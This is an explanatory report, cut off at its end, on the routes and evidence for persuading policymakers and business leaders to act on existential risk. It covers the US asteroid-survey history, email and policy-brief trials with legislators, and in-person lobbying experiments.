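# Moving policymakers and business leaders to act on existential risk: the routes and the evidence for them

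## What it means to move a decision-maker, and how the evidence is graded

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual candidates include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, very large asteroids and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Researchers and campaigners can seldom prevent such outcomes alone, because governments and companies control the relevant laws, budgets and research programmes. So they try to persuade the people in charge by sending them research, meeting them, running exercises for them, advising them from inside their institutions or organising pressure from outside. Whether any of this works depends a good deal on how one defines success.

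### Existential and global catastrophic risk

Most of the field uses the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. A risk is existential if it could bring the intelligent life that began on Earth to an early end, or permanently destroy most of the worthwhile future open to it. Extinction is the clearest example. A collapse from which civilisation never recovered would also qualify, as would a stable world regime that permanently blocked further progress, even if billions of people survived. Global catastrophic risk is a wider term that covers any risk of severe worldwide harm, whether or not humanity would recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe but very probably not an existential one.

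American law defines existential risk more narrowly. Congress put definitions of existential risk and global catastrophic risk into statute in December 2022, and the U.S. Code, under *Domestic Security*, limits existential risk to "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Bostrom's permanent tyranny falls outside that definition and could count only as a global catastrophic risk, if at all. An official who says existential risk is on the agenda may therefore mean something narrower than a campaigner who uses the same term.

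### Who can act

Legislators are the easiest decision-makers to reach and often the weakest. In Britain a backbencher, a member of parliament with no government post, can question ministers, speak in debates and introduce a private member's bill. The House of Commons sets aside thirteen Fridays a session for such bills, about 65 hours, according to the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament. About eighteen months into the session that opened in July 2024, four of them had become law, two of them about dogs, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Private Members' Bills* (2026). Even Kim Leadbeater's prominent bill on assisted dying ran out of time after completing its Commons stages, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank. The institute says the momentum behind government bills, by contrast, virtually guarantees that they pass.

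Ministers therefore matter more, and they do not always need a bill. The institute notes that many of their legal powers require little or no involvement by Parliament. Northern Bridge's university guide *Central government and the civil service* explains that civil servants advise ministers, do much of the work of developing legislation and then put it into effect. An official cannot overrule a minister but can decide what reaches the minister's desk and how it is worded.

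In companies, executives choose what to build, when to release it and how much to spend on safety. Boards appoint and dismiss executives, and shareholders elect boards, vote on resolutions and can sell their shares. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Christopher Nathan and Keith Hyams, 2021) cites an interviewee with long United Nations experience who said that the real decisions are probably made by firms, development banks, sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and insurers.

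### Five stages of outcome

An effort to move any of these people can succeed at five stages. They may notice the issue (attention). They may come to believe that the risk is real and worth acting on (belief). They may commit themselves publicly by signing a statement, co-sponsoring a bill or speaking in a debate (public position). They may use a power they hold, for example to pass a law or spend money (decision). Somebody may then carry out the decision (implementation). The American effort to find dangerous asteroids passed through all five stages, and each is documented.

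Attention to the hazard came largely through George Brown, who chaired the House science committee. Under his leadership, Congress first asked NASA to study the hazard in 1991, and the agency produced its Spaceguard Report the next year, as NASA recalled after his death. In July 1994 a comet struck Jupiter. According to a NASA announcement that August, the committee moved to require NASA to submit, by February 1995, a plan to catalogue the comets and asteroids more than about a kilometre across that cross Earth's orbit. Statements from 1991 and 1994, preserved in NASA's *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements* (2008), record the committee's belief that the chance of a large impact was extremely small, but the consequences were so great that it was prudent to prepare.

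By 2002 the question was whether to look for smaller objects as well. The House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005) records that NASA's own head of space science thought this premature and testified that NASA should play no part in a wider survey conducted from the ground. Representative Dana Rohrabacher still took a public position and introduced a bill in June 2004, which died in subcommittee. He tried again in March 2005, and that year Congress decided that NASA should find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. The committee's version of the bill would have authorised $20 million a year for two years, but Congress authorised no additional money, according to *Astronomy* magazine's *We still can't protect Earth from potentially hazardous asteroids*.

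NASA missed the deadline. By April 2025 it had found about 45 percent, as NASA's Office of Inspector General reported in *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The planetary defence office had one full-time civil servant, helped by one contractor. The space telescope that should complete the search will launch no earlier than September 2027, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026), and then needs to operate for ten to twelve years. The search would then finish in the late 2030s, more than fifteen years late.

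The effort succeeded on the asteroids that could cause a global catastrophe but stalled on the smaller ones that threaten cities and regions. *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025) recounts that NASA met its earlier goal of finding 90 percent of the objects a kilometre or more across, which could disturb the climate of the whole planet. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) reports that 874 of these had been found, with an estimated 50 to go. The search for smaller objects stalled partly for technical reasons. Many of them are dark, and the infrared telescope that can see them costs $1.6 billion, forty times what the committee had proposed to spend.

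Each step in this history could have failed for its own reasons. A legislator may accept the argument but keep quiet for fear of looking odd. A bill may have a sponsor but get no floor time. A law may pass without funding, or give the task to an agency that never wanted it. The 2022 statute that defined existential risk also required an official assessment of global catastrophic risk within a year. The Department of Homeland Security published it about ten months late, according to the dates in Roger Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024). Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign wins the attention of 100 officials and that half of them pass each later stage. Fifty would be persuaded, 25 would say so in public, 12 or 13 would make a decision, and about six would see it carried out.

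People also do not always go through the stages in order. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress, and the two changed a few words in a directive so that a significant sum went to relevant ethics research. According to the interviewee, the member neither cared about the issue nor understood it. The decision did not depend on what the formally responsible person believed, so a survey of members' opinions would have missed it.

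"Impact" can therefore mean very different things. In *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge tells its researchers that the indicators of policy impact range from new skills to new topics in strategy. Both are real outcomes, but they fall well short of a funded programme. The same is true of a signature on a statement, which the campaign to brief British parliamentarians on extinction risk from AI asks them for.

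### Kinds of evidence

Claiming that a route had an effect, at any stage, means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without that route. Nobody observes the counterfactual, so every method needs a stand-in for it.

A randomised trial has the best one. Chance decides who gets the intervention, so the two groups differ at the outset only by luck. Suppose that a group draws 100 of 200 legislators' offices by lot and offers each of them a meeting. Forty accept. Six months later 12 of the 100 offices with an offer have backed a bill, against 8 of the 100 without. The intention-to-treat effect is the average outcome among those assigned to the intervention minus the average among the rest:

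12% − 8% = 4 percentage points.

This figure rightly includes the sixty offices that never took the meeting. Offices that accept a meeting on asteroids probably cared about asteroids already, so comparing the forty that accepted with everyone else would mistake their prior interest for an effect of the meeting. If the offer has no effect without a meeting, dividing the four points by the acceptance rate of 0.4 gives an effect of ten points on the offices that accepted because of the offer.

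The 95 percent confidence interval in this example runs from roughly −4 to +12 points, so the result is compatible with no effect. Parliaments are small, so even a trial that split all 650 members of the House of Commons in half, with the same rates of support, would produce an interval that just includes zero. Members also talk to one another, which exposes the comparison group to the intervention. Trials are best suited to written information, since a sender can reach thousands of legislators cheaply, but researchers can't randomize whether a particular Congress passes a particular Act.

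A before-and-after survey puts the same questions to participants before and after an event, with no comparison group. It records whether their answers changed, usually at the stage of belief. It cannot separate the effect of the event from that of the week's news, participants' wish to please the organisers, or the tendency of people who were already changing their minds to attend. For example, early in the Covid-19 crisis, Nathan and Hyams asked a British research official about future threats, and the official agreed that the answer would have been different a year earlier. If the official had attended a workshop during that year, its organisers might have attributed the change to the workshop.

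Comparing a campaign with similar ones gives a base rate for how often efforts of its type succeed, which enthusiasts tend to lack. For example, a group relying on a private member's bill should know how few become law. It is hard to decide which campaigns count as similar, and failed campaigns are less well documented than successful ones.

A case history traces one sequence of events through documents and dates, which can rule out some explanations. For example, the comet of 1994 cannot have started congressional interest in asteroids, because Brown's request came three years earlier. But archival research cannot settle whether the comet was necessary for what followed.

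Participants' testimony is often the only source on motive, and people can say what they feared, which words put them off and who was in the room. But it is the weakest evidence of effect, because people are poor judges of their own influence. The United Nations veteran whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed thought that a brief conversation with a future fund adviser might be the most influential act of their career, but said they would never know.

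How well a study supports its own claim is a separate question from how far that claim applies to existential risk. A sound trial on school funding may show a great deal about how legislators handle evidence but little about how they respond to a danger that has never occurred.

### What officials say stands in the way

Nathan and Hyams's study provides useful evidence, all of it testimony. Between late 2019 and 2020, they interviewed 16 people for thirty to eighty minutes each. The interviewees were civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and people from civil society and the private sector. All had roles in the governance of AI or biotechnology, though not all worked directly on catastrophes. The researchers started with trusted contacts and followed referrals, then sorted the transcripts into four themes.

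Nathan and Hyams named one theme scepticism. Interviewees across institutions and technologies thought existing arrangements were inadequate and expected governments to act only after a disaster. In early 2020, a United Nations health security specialist said of pandemics that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Nathan and Hyams grouped remarks about power and incentives under another theme, realism: states put their own citizens first, agencies compete for budgets and mandates, and public health bodies struggle to secure steady funding. One interviewee suggested instead that lawmakers are simply overstretched, likening them to single parents with three jobs.

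Interviewees were more hopeful about influence. They believed that a capable individual could shift policy, especially through the choice of words and early on, before parties had taken sides. If a health ministry asks the treasury for "preparedness" money, the treasury will reply that the term has no standard definition in budgeting. One interviewee said that talk of global catastrophic risk scares senior leaders, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another hoped that within a few years one could mention global catastrophic risk to a general without seeming like a doomsday prepper. On the last theme, governance outside government, interviewees placed hope in codes of conduct, research funders, scientific norms and finance.

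Nathan and Hyams used these interviews to draw up a table of obstacles. Within institutions, they listed short-term incentives, unhelpful policy language, the inertia of existing policy and the topic's tendency to slip off the agenda. In society at large, they listed economic and strategic competition. In their view, better language and persistent officials may fix neglect that is nearly accidental, but overcoming rivalry between states or the pressure of the next election will probably require broader political support. They also warn, citing research on climate policy, that senior decision-makers there have long accepted the science and still do not act decisively.

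The study found no new obstacles at the individual level, perhaps because the interviewees were reporting on themselves. The sixteen interviewees were reached through the researchers' contacts, so they cannot represent policymakers in general, and Nathan and Hyams do not claim that they do. The interviews show that some people close to policy hold these attitudes, but not how common the attitudes are.

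### Why existential risk is a hard case

Some of these obstacles would hamper any long-range policy, but existential risk adds others. Governments usually learn by reacting to something that has gone wrong, limiting the damage and then writing better rules. Bostrom points out that this method fails when there is no opportunity to learn from the failure. No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so advocates have no precedent to cite, and estimates of the probabilities rest heavily on judgement.

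The benefits are also spread very widely. Safety from extinction is a global public good, because nobody can exclude others from it and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. A country with a twentieth of the world's people that pays to reduce the risk gets roughly a twentieth of the benefit to those now alive. Bostrom argues that even a world government would capture only a small fraction of the benefit, because most of the beneficiaries would live in later generations and can neither pay nor vote.

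Elections make this worse, and public support does not fix it. Six in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2023 that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, yet the Inspector General still found that single civil servant two years later. People can favour a policy without letting it affect their vote, and a minister who prevents a disaster has no visible result to point to at the next election.

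Asteroids are one of the easier existential risks to address. Astronomers can estimate how many remain undiscovered, and any state with a space industry could build a defence by itself. Bostrom notes that dangerous technologies may require every state to cooperate, since one defector could undo the efforts of the rest. Evidence from asteroid policy may therefore make persuasion on engineered pathogens or AI look more promising than it is.

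A campaign could succeed at all five stages, including implementation, and still fail to reduce existential risk or even increase it. The effect of a policy is hard to measure because nobody can count the extinctions it averted. Bostrom also warns that leaders could exploit speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security services or curbs on civil liberties, and that the net result might be more existential risk.

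## Sending lawmakers research and messages in writing

Writing to decision-makers is the cheapest route. A researcher or campaigner condenses a finding or an argument into a page or two, links to it in an email and sends the email to every official on a list. The message affects policy only if someone opens it, reads it, believes it and uses it in a speech, a bill or a budget. American state legislators are convenient subjects for testing this, because there are more than 7,000 of them and most have an email address on file. None of the trials so far concerns existential risk. One is about AI policy, and the others cover subjects such as child abuse, Covid-19 and local taxes.

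### Opening and reading

*Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest count of how many recipients drop out at each step. In spring 2021, the researchers sent nearly every US state legislator two emails, two weeks apart, about child abuse and neglect and the mental illness that can follow. Each email linked to a one-page policy brief and offered a consultation with the lead researcher. An invisible image in each email recorded when someone opened it.

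| | First email | Second email |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 6,509 | 6,153 |
| Opened | 1,220 (18.7%) | 1,089 (17.7%) |
| Clicked through to the brief | 208 (3.2%) | 142 (2.3%) |
| Asked for a consultation | 16 | 22 |

These counts are approximate. Some mail programs block the hidden image, so the true number of openings was probably higher, and the person who opened the email may have been an aide. Open rates are not very different among people with a professional interest in the subject. Cochrane Public Health Europe, a network that summarises health research, emailed fifteen summaries to health specialists and officials in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, and the median open rate was 26 percent, according to *Dissemination of Evidence by Cochrane Public Health Europe in German-Speaking Countries*.

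Subject lines affect whether legislators open an email. Purtle and colleagues sent three versions of theirs. When the subject line and text promised figures on the economic cost of child abuse in the legislator's own state, 22.8 percent of recipients opened the first email. The rate was 14.9 percent for the version with state figures on abuse but no costs, and 18.5 percent for the version with national figures and no costs. But about 3 percent of every group clicked through to the brief. The increase in openings came entirely from Democrats, 28.4 percent of whom opened the version with costs, compared with 19.3 percent for the national version. Among Republicans, the two rates were nearly identical.

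Even the gain in openings is less certain than one might expect from a study with 6,509 recipients. Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states to each version so that people in the same legislature would not compare different emails. The study therefore compared groups of states, and there are only fifty states. Once the researchers allowed for this, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

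*Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* (2022) reports four quick trials in which a Pennsylvania State University team emailed legislators fact sheets on Covid-19, police violence and domestic violence. Putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and choosing recipients by their committee raised engagement most often. How common the problem was in a recipient's state mostly made no difference. Both tactics cost almost nothing, and there is no obvious reason they would fail for an email about pandemics or AI. Most people who open an email never follow the link, so Purtle and colleagues advise putting the main message in the email itself.

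### An email trial on AI policy

The trial closest in subject to existential risk is reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023). In late 2021, the two political scientists worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six messages. There were three types of message: a control with background on the think tank and a link to its website, expert information with a fact sheet, and a narrative. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and the other about ethics and society. Every message also invited the office to a webinar for state legislators that December.

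One narrative was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if it clicked on the material or the registration link, or attended the webinar. Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and narratives raised it by 34 percent. The researchers concluded that the two worked equally well. It also made no difference whether the message was about competition or ethics.

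These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many offices would have engaged anyway. If 3 percent of the control group had engaged, roughly the share who clicked in the child abuse trial, a 34 percent increase would raise the rate to about 4 percent. That is about one more office in every hundred, or 73 more if the think tank had sent the narrative to all 7,300. This may be well worth having for a mass email, since the additional offices cost nothing to reach. A campaign that needs the support of a particular committee chair can expect much less from it.

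Schiff and Schiff measured only attention, not whether anyone came to see AI as more dangerous or supported a bill. Clicks may also depend more on the link than on the argument, because a story or a fact sheet is more inviting than an organisation's home page.

According to Schiff and Schiff's summary of their work, legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more overall, and so did legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI law. Legislators in those states had less experience of the subject and presumably fewer people competing to explain it to them. However, the legislatures with the least information often also have no one to read the email.

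### Stories and expert information

The AI trial suggests that telling a story does not reduce the attention a message gets, even on a technical subject. It does not show that advocates should tell stories, and findings on whether stories win agreement conflict. Purtle and colleagues cite a survey experiment in which fictional stories about affected families increased support for childcare policies among Democratic legislators but reduced it among Republicans.

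Research on the general public is no more consistent. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) reports an online experiment with about 6,000 people on the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022. Information about the law did not affect climate advocacy. A short fictional film about campaigners, presented as a loose backstory to the law, increased donations to lobbying organisations by 19 percent and searches for information about climate marches by 54 percent. But in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a trial with 1,654 participants, letters from an imagined person or child in the future did no better than a factual climate report. Donations did not differ, and the confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale of support for climate policy.

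The film and the letters differed in many ways, so it is uncertain why their results differed. One possibility is that the film gave people a reason to think political action works. It strengthened their belief in government's responsiveness to citizens by half a standard deviation, compared with 0.07 for information alone. Legislators already know how laws pass, so they may learn less from such a story.

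### Whether officials change their minds

Policy briefs are a standard product of research projects, but there is little evidence that they persuade. In *What is the impact of a policy brief?*, Masset, Gaarder and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned readers to different versions of a brief about agricultural programmes or to a control group, and asked for their opinions before and after. The brief helped some readers form an opinion, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed the minds of those who already had one.

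The readers were unusually receptive. The team had invited 75,000 people from the mailing lists of development agencies, and about one percent responded, according to a World Economic Forum summary (2015). Research to Action (2012), a site for people who communicate research, describes the about 800 participants as self-selected, highly educated and interested in the topic. A brief that does not change the minds of readers like these is unlikely to change the mind of a busy minister who disagrees with it. *Passing on the Hot Potato* (Beynon, Gaarder and colleagues, 2012), a companion article, concludes that a brief has no linear effect on its readers, who can respond to it in several ways.

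Officials change their estimates when someone gives them a clear number from a good study. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested this with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, about half of them mayors, at conferences in 2017 and 2018. Each official guessed how much an early childhood programme would improve children's cognitive skills in their own municipality. The researchers then let them bid for the result of a real evaluation, using tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. The average bid was worth about $36. Most participants received the result whatever they bid, so the experiment did not depend on the highest bidders.

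On average, the officials moved roughly a third of the way from their own guess towards the study's result. About a quarter did not move at all. The officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones but did not distinguish between studies from rich and developing countries. The researchers found no sign that officials favoured results that confirmed their existing views. However, the officials made their second guess only minutes after the first, and some may have felt expected to change it.

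How far should an official move? Statisticians have a standard answer, which Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, use as their benchmark:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = u ÷ (u + s)

Here u is the variance of the official's own estimate, a measure of how unsure they are, and s is the variance of the study's result. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise test scores by 2 points and a study finds 6. If both variances are 1, k is one half and the official should expect 4 points. If the study is less precise, with a variance of 9, k is one tenth and the official should expect 2.4 points.

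Vivalt and Coville tested officials, aid agency staff and researchers against this rule, mostly at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. At the workshops, 162 of the 526 eligible people completed the survey. Participants assigned probabilities to a programme's possible effects, saw evidence with randomly varied results and precision, and then revised their probabilities. They responded more to good news than to bad, and gave too little weight to the evidence's precision. Together these errors could lead them to expect an effect almost 10 percent larger than the rule would give. They were also overconfident, as the range in which they were 95 percent confident was 31 percent narrower than it should have been.

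Unlike Vivalt and Coville, Hjort and colleagues found no tilt toward good news among the Brazilian officials. But both experiments found that participants gave too little weight to precision. Among the studies shown to the Brazilian officials, one from Colombia had about eleven times as many participants as one from Jamaica. On Hjort and colleagues' assumptions, officials should have given the Colombian study about eleven times as much weight relative to their prior views, but they gave it less than twice as much. Writers of briefs can partly correct for this by stating the sample size, which Vivalt and Coville's participants responded to more sensibly than to the equivalent confidence interval.

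### Whether officials use what they read

The most persistent email campaign in these trials sent each office up to 75 emails over a year, about one or two a week. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, selected state legislators on health committees in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. They assigned 3,034 of the legislators' offices to the programme, called SCOPE, and 1,016 to a control group. Each email came from a named researcher, who linked to a short fact sheet on a subject legislative staff had been asking about and offered to answer questions.

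To measure the outcome, the team searched the legislators' social media posts about Covid-19 for some 200 phrases that suggest the use of research, such as "data shows" or "evidence-based". Offices in the programme produced 24 percent more of these posts, with a confidence interval from 4 to 48 percent. The team estimates the total gain at 789 posts over sixteen months, or about one for every four offices. If every office received all 75 emails, the programme sent nearly 290 emails for each additional post.

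This is a real effect on public behaviour, which few trials measure, but it does not amount to taking a public position. A legislator can write "data shows" in front of a false claim, and Scott and colleagues did not check whether the posts were accurate. Under the programme, posts that mentioned data and analysis also rose by 67 percent, while those that referred to producing or sharing new knowledge fell by 69 percent. (The paper's abstract gives the fall as 31 percent, apparently a misreading of a rate ratio of 0.31.) One explanation the team offers is that legislators who received plenty of research saw less need to ask for more. That would be a drawback for anyone whose main request is more research.

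Each SCOPE mailing led on average to two substantial exchanges between the researcher and an office, such as a meeting or an invitation to testify. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of the fact sheets from that of these exchanges.

Only one of these experiments measured whether information affected policymakers' decisions. In late 2016, Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a national convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. An instructor explained that letters reminding people to pay their taxes increase the number who do, described the supporting studies and handed out a printed brief. Of the invited mayors, 37.9 percent attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities to ask whether they were using reminders.

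In the control group, 31.7 percent were. Attending the session raised the figure by 10.3 percentage points among mayors who came because of the invitation. Averaged over everyone invited, the effect was about four points. The 10.3-point estimate is encouraging but uncertain, because its standard error is 5.3 points and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 21. Tax officials in the municipalities whose mayors attended also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, which suggests that the mayors passed the information on.

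The mayors in this experiment heard the evidence in person, at an event run by an association they trusted. When the researchers later emailed a link to the same brief to invited mayors who had stayed away, few clicked on it. Hjort and colleagues also concede that a plain recommendation without evidence might have worked as well, although people often cite the experiment as proof that research changes policy.

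The policy was very easy to adopt. Letters are cheap, and a mayor can order them without waiting for a higher level of government. Several randomised trials had shown that they work, including one in Peru where a reminder increased compliance by 10 percent. They bring in money during the mayor's term and offend almost nobody. A third of municipalities already used some kind of reminder, so a cautious mayor could copy a neighbour. Hjort and colleagues chose the letters partly for these reasons, and they warn that a change in belief may not lead as readily to policies that are costly, technically demanding or politically sensitive.

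### A risk with no proven remedy

Most proposals on existential risk impose costs immediately, and no trial can show that a rule on gene synthesis or a limit on AI training lowers the probability of extinction. The ten-point rise in Brazil is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the effect of this kind of persuasion than as a forecast.

Beliefs about existential risk are also harder to move. A brief can't give a sample size for an estimate of the chance that engineered pathogens or superintelligence will end civilisation. In the updating rule, such an estimate has a very large variance, so k is close to zero and a careful official who already holds a view should barely move. Real officials might move further, since Vivalt and Coville's participants paid little attention to precision. An advocate who quotes a single probability without its range would be relying on that mistake, and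 an opponent could do the same with a reassuring number. If officials discount bad news, the opponent would have the advantage. But the bad news in those experiments was that a programme worked less well than hoped, and a warning of catastrophe may have a different effect.

The results on attention apply best to existential risk, though for AI they are already dated. When Schiff and Schiff sent their emails in 2021, few legislators had a settled view of AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes how early state AI bills won support from both parties, in part because legislators deferred to academics and other nonpartisan experts. Since then, lobbying has become better coordinated and the parties have begun to divide. An email about AI now competes with more messages and reaches more legislators who have already made up their minds. The brief on agriculture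 failed to persuade readers like these. On less familiar risks, legislators may still have few settled views and receive fewer messages, as they did on AI in 2021.

Senders can also make a request similar to the reminder letter. A legislator can easily question a minister or ask an agency for a report without anyone's permission, and the American search for asteroids began with a request for a study. None of these trials tested such a request, but the conditions that helped in Brazil apply to it much better than to a treaty. The sender would still have to show that the report led to further action.

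## Meeting lawmakers and their staff in person

In a briefing, someone explains an issue to a decision-maker or their staff, and often ends with a request. This takes far more work than sending an email, because someone has to get the appointment, travel to it and prepare for questions. But people can leave an email unopened, whereas in a meeting they hear the message and can challenge claims that sound doubtful. Many campaigners think briefings are worth the effort, including ControlAI, which briefs British parliamentarians on extinction risk from AI. The trials of such meetings concern less alarming subjects, such as veterans' benefits, child welfare and a ban on a chemical. They measured whether lawmakers took a public position or cited research, and none could show that a meeting led to a law.

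### Who gets a meeting

In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal American campaign group, emailed 191 members of the House of Representatives asking them to meet about a dozen of its local supporters. The group wanted the members to co-sponsor the chemical ban by publicly adding their names to the bill. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, randomized whether the email described the visitors as constituents (127 cases) or campaign donors (64 cases). Both descriptions were true, and the rest of the request was identical.

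Of the 127 offices that expected constituents, 3 (2.4 percent) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 8 of the 64 (12.5 percent) that expected donors. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006), but its size is very uncertain because there were so few of these meetings. The offices were about equally willing to grant some kind of meeting, at 43 percent for constituents and 48 percent for donors, so the word "donors" mainly affected whom the visitors met. Most of the other meetings were with a legislative assistant or someone from the district office.

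A group without wealthy supporters should therefore expect to meet an aide. Such a meeting can still be useful, since aides draft bills and advise on them, and one of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees changed a spending directive by persuading an aide alone. More persistence might also have helped CREDO Action, which stopped after two emails to treat every office the same. It is unclear whether the meetings won any support for the bill. Nine members co-sponsored it during the study, the same proportion of each group, and several of them had never answered the meeting request. Kalla and Broockman say these numbers are too small to show what access achieves.

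### A briefing from the caucus intern

Access is much easier in a small legislature, especially for someone who already works there. In 2015 Adam Zelizer, then a doctoral student, became the unpaid intern of the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of legislators in a southern state he does not name. All 76 legislators he approached agreed to a meeting, and he met 74 of them in person.

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) describes a trial that Zelizer built into these meetings. He prepared research on sixteen bills to help veterans and randomly chose four for each legislator. In about fifteen minutes, he explained what problem each of the four addressed, how it would change the law and what it would cost, and he handed over a one-page report. Because each legislator heard about only some of the bills, Zelizer could compare support across 1,216 combinations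 of legislator and bill, which partly overcomes the problem that parliaments have too few members for ordinary trials.

Legislators co-sponsored 13.5 percent of the bills Zelizer had briefed them on and 8.1 percent of those he had not. His dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), gives the gain as 5.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.1 to 9.6. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), he said that talking to twenty legislators about a bill won one co-sponsor.

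Zelizer's briefings probably didn't raise co-sponsorship mainly by making legislators aware that the bills existed. He checked this by looking at the six bills that reached the House floor, where every member would have come across them. The briefings raised co-sponsorship about as much on those bills (5.8 points) as on the rest (5.2 points).

One bill contained a serious drafting error, and Zelizer's briefing on it was critical. Legislators who heard the briefing were 16 percentage points less likely to co-sponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it, even though the sponsor had corrected the error by then. This is only one bill, which Zelizer picked out afterwards, and the co-sponsorship result could be due to chance. Still, it suggests that legislators were responding to the content of the briefing and not just doing a pleasant visitor a favor.

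The briefings had little effect on legislators who had little in common with a bill's sponsor. Most of the gain came from legislators who often co-sponsored the sponsor's other bills, although this pattern was not statistically reliable on every measure Zelizer tried. The information seems to have helped legislators support bills they were already inclined to support.

### The same information from an advocate and a staffer

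Zelizer's position inside the legislature may have mattered as much as his research. In March 2016 he went back for another session, and this time an outside advocate also gave briefings. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports the results of this experiment and three others.

The advocate was a disabled veteran and former intern in the legislature who still attended the caucus's meetings and interviewed legislators on his own public-access television show. He and Zelizer, who again acted as the caucus staffer, offered the same information about sixteen new veterans' bills. Of the 81 legislators, 24 were randomly assigned to the advocate, 29 to Zelizer and 28 to neither. Four of the bills were then randomly selected for each legislator who was due a briefing. The advocate reported meeting 22 of his legislators, and Zelizer met 25 of his.

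| | No briefing | Citizen advocate | Legislative staffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of legislator and bill | 1,084 | 96 | 116 |
| Co-sponsored | 16.3% | 13.5% | 26.7% |
| Raw difference from no briefing | | −2.8 points | +10.4 points |
| Difference after adjusting for the bills | | −1.2 points | +4.0 points |
| 95 percent interval for the adjusted difference | | −5.3 to +2.9 | −2.1 to +10.1 |

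More than half of the staffer's ten-point gain was luck. Two bills that many legislators would have co-sponsored anyway came up unusually often among those he drew. Suppose, for example, that without a briefing 80 percent of legislators would co-sponsor each of two popular bills and 10 percent would co-sponsor each of the other fourteen. The popular bills should make up an eighth of the briefings, in which case 19 percent of the combinations would end in co-sponsorship even if the briefings had no effect. If the popular bills happened to make up a fifth, the figure would be 24 percent, so chance alone would give the staffer an apparent gain of five points.

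Camp and colleagues corrected for this by comparing, for each bill, the legislators briefed on it with those who were not. The staffer's gain fell to 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so the result is compatible with no effect.

They conclude that the information was influential when it came from a staffer but not when it came from a lobbyist. The experiment is too small to establish this. The adjusted estimates for the two men differ by about five points, with an interval of roughly −2 to +12 points if the estimates are treated as independent. The lobbyist's figures are also compatible with a small gain of about a point.

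The evidence that the staffer's briefings worked comes mainly from the previous year. Zelizer pooled the two sessions and estimated a gain of 4.5 points (standard error 1.9), the best figure available for this kind of meeting. But the comparison of messengers involves only one advocate and one staffer. They may have differed in how clearly they explained a bill, and the staffer was also the researcher running the study.

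The three other experiments in *The Limits of Lobbying* did not involve meetings. Between 2016 and 2018, a college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association sent information about higher education funding to about 200 legislators in a northern state, by email and in one experiment also by post, and asked them to tweet their support. Hardly any did. In the college lobbyist's two experiments, legislators who received information sheets made 3 and 5 endorsements, compared with 6 and 7 from those who did not. In the trade association's experiment, nobody in either group tweeted. These results fit the evidence that policy briefs seldom persuade anyone, but they don't show what a lobbyist can do face to face.

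The advocate's meetings took place when the wording of the bills was largely settled. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence while a bill is being written, or over the few people who decide whether it advances. Their experiment tested the harder task of recruiting many ordinary legislators to support a finished bill.

### Lobbying over a meal

Professional lobbyists evidently believe the setting matters. In *Social Lobbying*, Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does by working with a lobbying firm in California. The firm randomly assigned the state's legislators to three groups. It asked legislators in one group to meet at their Capitol offices, asked those in another to meet at a restaurant, and left the third group alone. At each meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a policy and say so on social media.

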